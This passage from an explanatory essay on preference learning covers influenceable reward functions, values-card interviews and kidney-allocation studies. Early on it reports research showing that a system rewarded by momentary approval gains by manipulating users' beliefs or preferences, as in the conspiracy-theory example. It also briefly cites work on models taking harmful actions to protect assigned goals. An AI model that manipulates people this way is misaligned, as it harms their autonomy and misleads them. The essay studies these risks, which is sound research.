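A learner may also cause the changes it is trying to interpret. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI systems whose actions affect how people judge those actions. They write *θ_t* for the person's cognitive state at time *t*, which includes beliefs, preferences and emotions, and let each cognitive state have its own reward function. A system that tries to satisfy people at every moment maximises the expected value of

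$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here *s_t* is the situation, *a_t* is the system's action and *H* is the number of steps. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommendation services that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to this objective, because each click expresses what the user wants at the time.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one gives a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one gives +100. The total reward is zero after two steps and positive after that. The best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is therefore to convert Bob, even though he would originally have wanted the system never to show him conspiracy theories.

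As a conspiracy theorist, Bob wants the system to keep showing him the theories even if he later stops believing them, so asking him afterwards would not reveal a problem. A change therefore doesn't count as a correction just because the person later approves of it. The learner also has to check whether the beliefs behind the approval are true.

We can't settle the matter from the numbers alone either. Suppose the same rewards describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them. The mathematics is identical, but the influence now looks like good teaching. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure may sometimes not be enough to identify the right objective. They compare eight candidate objectives, which differ in whose judgment counts.

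| Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system can gain by changing the person early |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | An early view can become locked in |
| The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help them improve on that development |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
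| The person now, looking one step ahead | The system can still favour quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One privileged version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version the person could become | The system may be able to do nothing at all |

Informed-preference theories belong in the seventh row because they privilege the version of the person who knows the facts. Even a well-chosen version can lead to odd results. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though his new standards assign each step a reward of −10.

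The incentive also applies to beliefs. If a system's monthly reward depends on how much Ana likes a legal kidney market, the system can raise her score from −2 to +5 by lowering her estimate of exploitation from 80% to 10%. It gains 7 points a month whether or not the new estimate is true. Hackenburg and colleagues found accurate and inaccurate claims about equally persuasive, so the reward may not favor accurate ones.

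The rule in the last row of the table is the most cautious. It allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. Because Carroll and colleagues include beliefs in the cognitive state, this rule would block even a genuine correction. For example, Dov as he is now would veto legal payment as firmly as Carla would.

The rule becomes less restrictive if the system separates beliefs from values and lets each version of a person judge the actual outcome. Dov values free donation both before and after he sees the evidence. If donation would survive legal payment, both versions of Dov can accept it. If the system has deceived him and donation would collapse, both would reject it. If the system wears down Carla's objection, the original Carla still vetoes the sale. To apply the rule this way, the system must know how payment would affect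 free donation, and it must not mistake Carla's objection for one like Dov's.

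## Asking for reasons as well as choices

The obvious way to avoid mistaking Carla for Dov is to ask them why they refuse. Most preference learning doesn't collect reasons, but researchers who ask for them have found that people often make the same choice for very different reasons, and that explaining a choice sometimes changes it.

### What a ranking leaves out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should not treat preferences as the basic material for making AI systems act on human values. A preference only ranks two options. People construct that ranking from their reasons, and a system that learns the ranking without the reasons has little basis for judging an option nobody has ranked.

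They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates each option by several separate concepts, such as helpfulness or honesty, then weighs these judgments against one another as far as possible, and finally acts on the result. Forecasts like Ana's and Dov's would enter at the first stage, and refusals to trade like Carla's and Dov's at the second.

People can also be unable to weigh their options against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one with material security and no political freedom. This person may have no preference between the two but still not consider them equally good. One way to check is to offer a slightly higher salary for moving, since someone who found the options exactly equal would then move, but someone who could not compare them would still be torn. A survey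 that forces a choice records a preference in both cases.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may carry too little information to recover the concepts behind them. They suggest that language models could help, because they have learned from text how people use words like "helpful". They also conclude that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people concerned have agreed on, instead of matching anyone's preferences. But those people would still need to separate ends from means. If patients, donors and doctors negotiated a standard for an AI system that advises on transplants, Dov would argue from his forecast, and any mistake in it could end up in the standard.

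### A chatbot that asks what matters

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built an interview around the distinction between ends and means. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone who picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it allows an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something the person cherishes.

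The participants were 500 Americans who matched the country's mix of ages, sexes and political affiliations. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. The participant told GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, what the chatbot should consider in its reply. GPT-4 then asked what the participant pays attention to in similar choices, and sometimes about past experiences or people the participant admires. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to check that these criteria mattered to the participant in themselves. GPT-4 wrote up the criteria as a "values card", which the participant could edit. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who had started with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

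GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which an imaginary person moves from one card's values to another's, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the cards with PageRank, an algorithm known for ranking web pages. It places a card high when people judge it wiser than other highly placed cards.

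About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. These answers show that people recognised themselves in their cards, but they are weak evidence that GPT-4 had sorted ends from means correctly.

A good interview with Dov would record that he wants people to give organs freely. It would leave out the ban, which is only his means to that end. An AI system with better information could then serve that end even if his forecast were wrong, much as Marklund and Van Roy's robot keeps a person's rewards but plans with its own map.

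The interview could easily go wrong with Carla. When a participant offers a rule, GPT-4 may ask what good thing the rule is there to enable. That question makes sense only if the rule is a means. Carla's rule isn't a means to anything, but if the chatbot kept asking politely, she might say that it protects the poor, and her card would then look like Ana's.

### Recording the "because"

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "thick models of value" for representations that keep this kind of structure. A ranking shows that a person puts honesty first, while a thick model could also show that she values it because it makes trust possible. Edelman and colleagues point out that someone who puts career before relationships produces the same ranking whether from ambition or from pressure by others. They also criticise systems that store values as plain text.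 An instruction to "be helpful" doesn't settle what to do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam.

They describe four ways to give values more structure. The first accepts only criteria that are part of living well, which would exclude acquiring wealth. The second requires a link to a real practice or moral experience. The third tests whether a value holds up from many standpoints, as honesty does. The fourth accepts a value only if it improves on an earlier one, for example by correcting an omission. Only the first directly separates ends from means. Honesty holds up from many standpoints partly because it is useful, and a person could value it for that reason alone.

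Recording people's reasons may help more than any of these tests. A model could store Dov's support for the ban together with his reason, that payment would end free donation. If a later study refuted that reason, the model could identify which conclusion to withdraw. But Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical. Their worked example is the moral graph, whose three creators are all among the paper's authors, so the paper provides no independent evidence that such interviews work.

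### Why one patient should get the kidney

Researchers have studied people's reasons in more detail for the related problem of which of two patients should receive a kidney. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) turned people's choices between patients into weights for a matching algorithm, though only as a proof of concept.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Participants said which features of a patient should count in deciding who gets a kidney, chose between patients in three pairs and explained their choices. They often used the same feature for different reasons. Some counted past drinking against a patient because it suggested that the patient would not look after the new kidney, and others because they blamed the patient for ignoring warnings. Participants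 treated time on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, a measure of years of suffering or a claim to a fair place in the queue.

A Bradley–Terry model would give drinking a negative weight whether participants expected it to harm the kidney or blamed the patient for it. A fact question could separate these two reasons. If participants learned that the patient no longer drinks and is as likely as anyone to keep the kidney healthy, only those who blamed the patient should still count the drinking.

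Simple models also misrepresent how people reason. Most add up features with fixed weights, but half the participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't reproduce. One participant counted dependents only as present or absent, because the suffering seemed enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Others ignored small differences, or gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

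Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about a feature while discussing it. One had dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, then decided that it indicated quality of life, a new link between a means and an end. Six participants were unsure of some judgments, and some wanted more information about the patients. Interviews can therefore help people form views as well as report them, so the reasons people give may not explain their earlier choices.

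In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built a model that can learn such rules. It first transforms each feature, for instance by applying a threshold, and then adds up the results. They tested it on choices by 55 people in two studies. It correctly predicted about 90% of choices in each, compared with 90% and 89% for logistic regression, a standard method that uses fixed weights. The model hardly improved prediction, but people can inspect its rules. In the rules it learned for one participant, extra years of life mattered only when a patient had no dependents. But it would fit the same curve for drinking whether the participant was using drinking to make a forecast or to assign blame.

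### The same question ten times

A single answer may not even be the one a person usually gives. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared in every session with the patients and their features in a different order.

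People repeated their usual answer about 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and 86% to 90% of the time on pairs that divided the participants. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study gave the same answer every time to every repeated pair.

Haste doesn't seem to explain this. On one divisive pair, people took longer on average to give their less usual answer (13.7 seconds) than their usual one (9.1 seconds). They wavered more when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores (*r* = 0.43), which suggests that many of these choices were close calls. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone who gives the same answer 86% of the time has a gap of about 1.8 between the options, slightly less than the gap of 2 for Ana and Ben.

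Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person predicted the same choice for about 80% of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. Models of a simulated person who always followed the same rules matched on only 89%, so about half of the disagreement between models of the same person probably comes from fitting them to so few answers.

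This wavering can produce false positives on fact questions. If Ben rejects payment, hears about safeguards and then accepts payment, the information about safeguards may not have caused the change.

### Testing a language model on the same distinctions

Direct tests of language models on taboo trade-offs are hard to find, and the closest studies use milder conflicts. *Model vs. User* (2026) sets self-direction against security, and concern for everyone's welfare against power, in scenarios where both sides have legitimate weight.

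*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies the conflict between honesty and kindness. In one scenario, a friend asks how a cake tasted, and the speaker privately rates it from one to five stars. The language model picks what the speaker would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The researchers then infer how much weight the model gives to informing the friend, to being kind and to appearing to balance the two.

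They also asked each model separately which phrases were true of a cake with a given number of stars, a step that most preference learning lacks. Measuring what each model took the words to mean let them attribute more of its choices to its goals. This resembles the economists' solution of measuring beliefs and utilities with different questions. Instructions to be informative or kind changed the weights the models gave to those goals in the expected direction, and changed them more than similar instructions changed people's.

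The form of a question may affect models' answers, as it did for Bartels and Medin's students. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites research in which models' priorities shifted when questions changed from multiple choice to open-ended. A model that rejects a taboo trade-off in a multiple-choice test might therefore accept it in conversation.

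Developers could test a reward model more directly by writing a message in which a user opposes kidney payments for Dov's reason, and adds that a convincing trial found no effect on free donation. The reward model would then score two replies, one explaining that the user's objection no longer applies and the other continuing to support the ban on the user's behalf. The first reply should score higher, but the second should score higher if the same message gives Carla's reason instead. If the first reply scores higher in both cases, the reward model is treating both objections as forecasts, and if the second does, it is treating both as ends.

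### Four steps and four people

A researcher can combine these methods into one procedure. The researcher first asks a price question, then asks an open question about the person's reasons before suggesting any. Next, the researcher asks a fact question about the harms the person named and measures whether the person believes the stipulation. The researcher repeats the questions some months later.

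The researcher should ask for the first choice before the explanation, because explaining a choice can change it. The explanation should come before the fact question, because the researcher uses it to decide which fact to vary. Ben and Carla name no harm, so the researcher asks them to suppose that payment causes neither exploitation nor a fall in free donation.

| Step | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dov |
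|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benefit rises from 6 to 10 | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| The researcher asks why | "It exploits the poor" | "I dislike the sale itself" | "Organs must never be for sale" | "It ends free donation" |
| The benefit is 6 and the harms will not happen | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| The researcher repeats the questions later | Usually the same | Usually the same | The same | The same |

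The price and fact questions already identify all four. The stated reasons distinguish Ana and Dov from each other and from the other two, but only if everyone knows their real reasons and states them honestly. Repeating the questions distinguishes the four from people whose first answers were careless or undecided, but not from one another. Doing this well takes more than one repetition. Even Ben would accept payment about one time in eight for no new reason.

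### How much one answer should count

A fact question can fail in both directions, so it should change the researcher's estimate without settling the matter. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher starts out 50% sure that a refusal rests on a factual belief. If it does, the fact question changes the answer 70% of the time. If it doesn't, the answer still changes 10% of the time, through wavering or a wish to please. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the refusal rests on a belief, given a change, is

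$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.875$$

The same calculation for 100 people who refuse looks like this.

| | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50 refusals that rest on a belief | 35 | 15 |
| 50 refusals that do not | 5 | 45 |
| **Share that rest on a belief** | **87.5%** | **25%** |

A changed answer raises the estimate from 50% to 87.5%, but an unchanged answer lowers it only to 25%. So a quarter of the people who don't change their answers are still like Ana or Dov. They may have doubted the stipulation, or the researcher may have removed the wrong harm.

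The result is sensitive to how often people waver. If they waver 18% of the time, the top of the range that Boerstler and colleagues give for divisive pairs, a changed answer would raise the estimate only to about 80%.

Checking whether people believe the stipulation makes an unchanged answer more informative. Suppose that this person fully accepts it, that both kinds of people are equally likely to accept it, and that 95% of belief-based refusals would then change. An unchanged answer lowers the estimated probability that the refusal is belief-based to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.90), or about 5%.

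Asking the same questions again later helps distinguish belief-based refusals from random wavering. Suppose a person whose answer changed the first time gives the same pair of answers six months later. Suppose also that people with belief-based refusals do this 95% of the time, and people who wavered do it 10% of the time. The estimated probability that this person's refusal is belief-based then rises from 87.5% to about 98.5%. But if people without belief-based refusals changed their answers to please the researcher, they will probably do so again, and the repetition will add almost no evidence.

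### Cost, leading questions and silence

Asking for reasons takes much longer than collecting votes. Contributing to the moral graph took the median participant 15 minutes, and a language model processed about 35,000 tokens (fragments of words) per person. Keswani and colleagues paid each interviewee at least $20. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 82 people for their larger study, but only 29 answered everything.

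At the average speed in that study, a person could make about 100 choices in 15 minutes. But 100 more votes on kidney payments would not distinguish Ana from Ben. A developer could collect ordinary comparisons from everyone and put a random sample through the full procedure, concentrating on topics where many people refuse to trade.

Another way to save money is active learning, in which an algorithm picks each question based on the answers so far. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated people. Active learning did well when their preferences were fairly steady and resembled the algorithm's model. When preferences changed drastically and patients had many features, or when the model was badly wrong, it did no better than random questions and sometimes worse. An algorithm whose model contains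 only a score for each option also would not select questions about beliefs, so it would keep refining Ana's score without finding out what the score depends on.

Leading questions are a risk at every step, especially when a language model conducts the interview. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's stories might sway participants about which values are wiser. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation it becomes hard to tell users' own views from the system's suggestions that they merely accepted. If researchers record each person's first explanation in that person's own words, they can compare later answers with it.

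The researcher can also measure the effect of the wording by asking a random half of the respondents "What would payment lead to?" and the other half "What is wrong with payment itself?" If 60% of the first group and 30% of the second named a harmful consequence, the wording would account for the difference of 30 percentage points. A plain "Why?" is less likely to steer the answer than either of these questions.

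Some people will refuse to take part. Carla may end the interview at the price question because she thinks even discussing a price is wrong. The researcher should let her skip that question and still ask for her reasons. Dov may be equally offended by the fact question, so refusing to answer it isn't evidence that an objection is an end. Others may distrust the researcher.

Leaving these people out would make the results look more certain than they are. If 80 out of 100 opponents answer the fact question and 40 of them change their minds, that is 50% of those who answered. The share of all 100 who would change their minds could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the other 20 would, to 60%, if all of them would.
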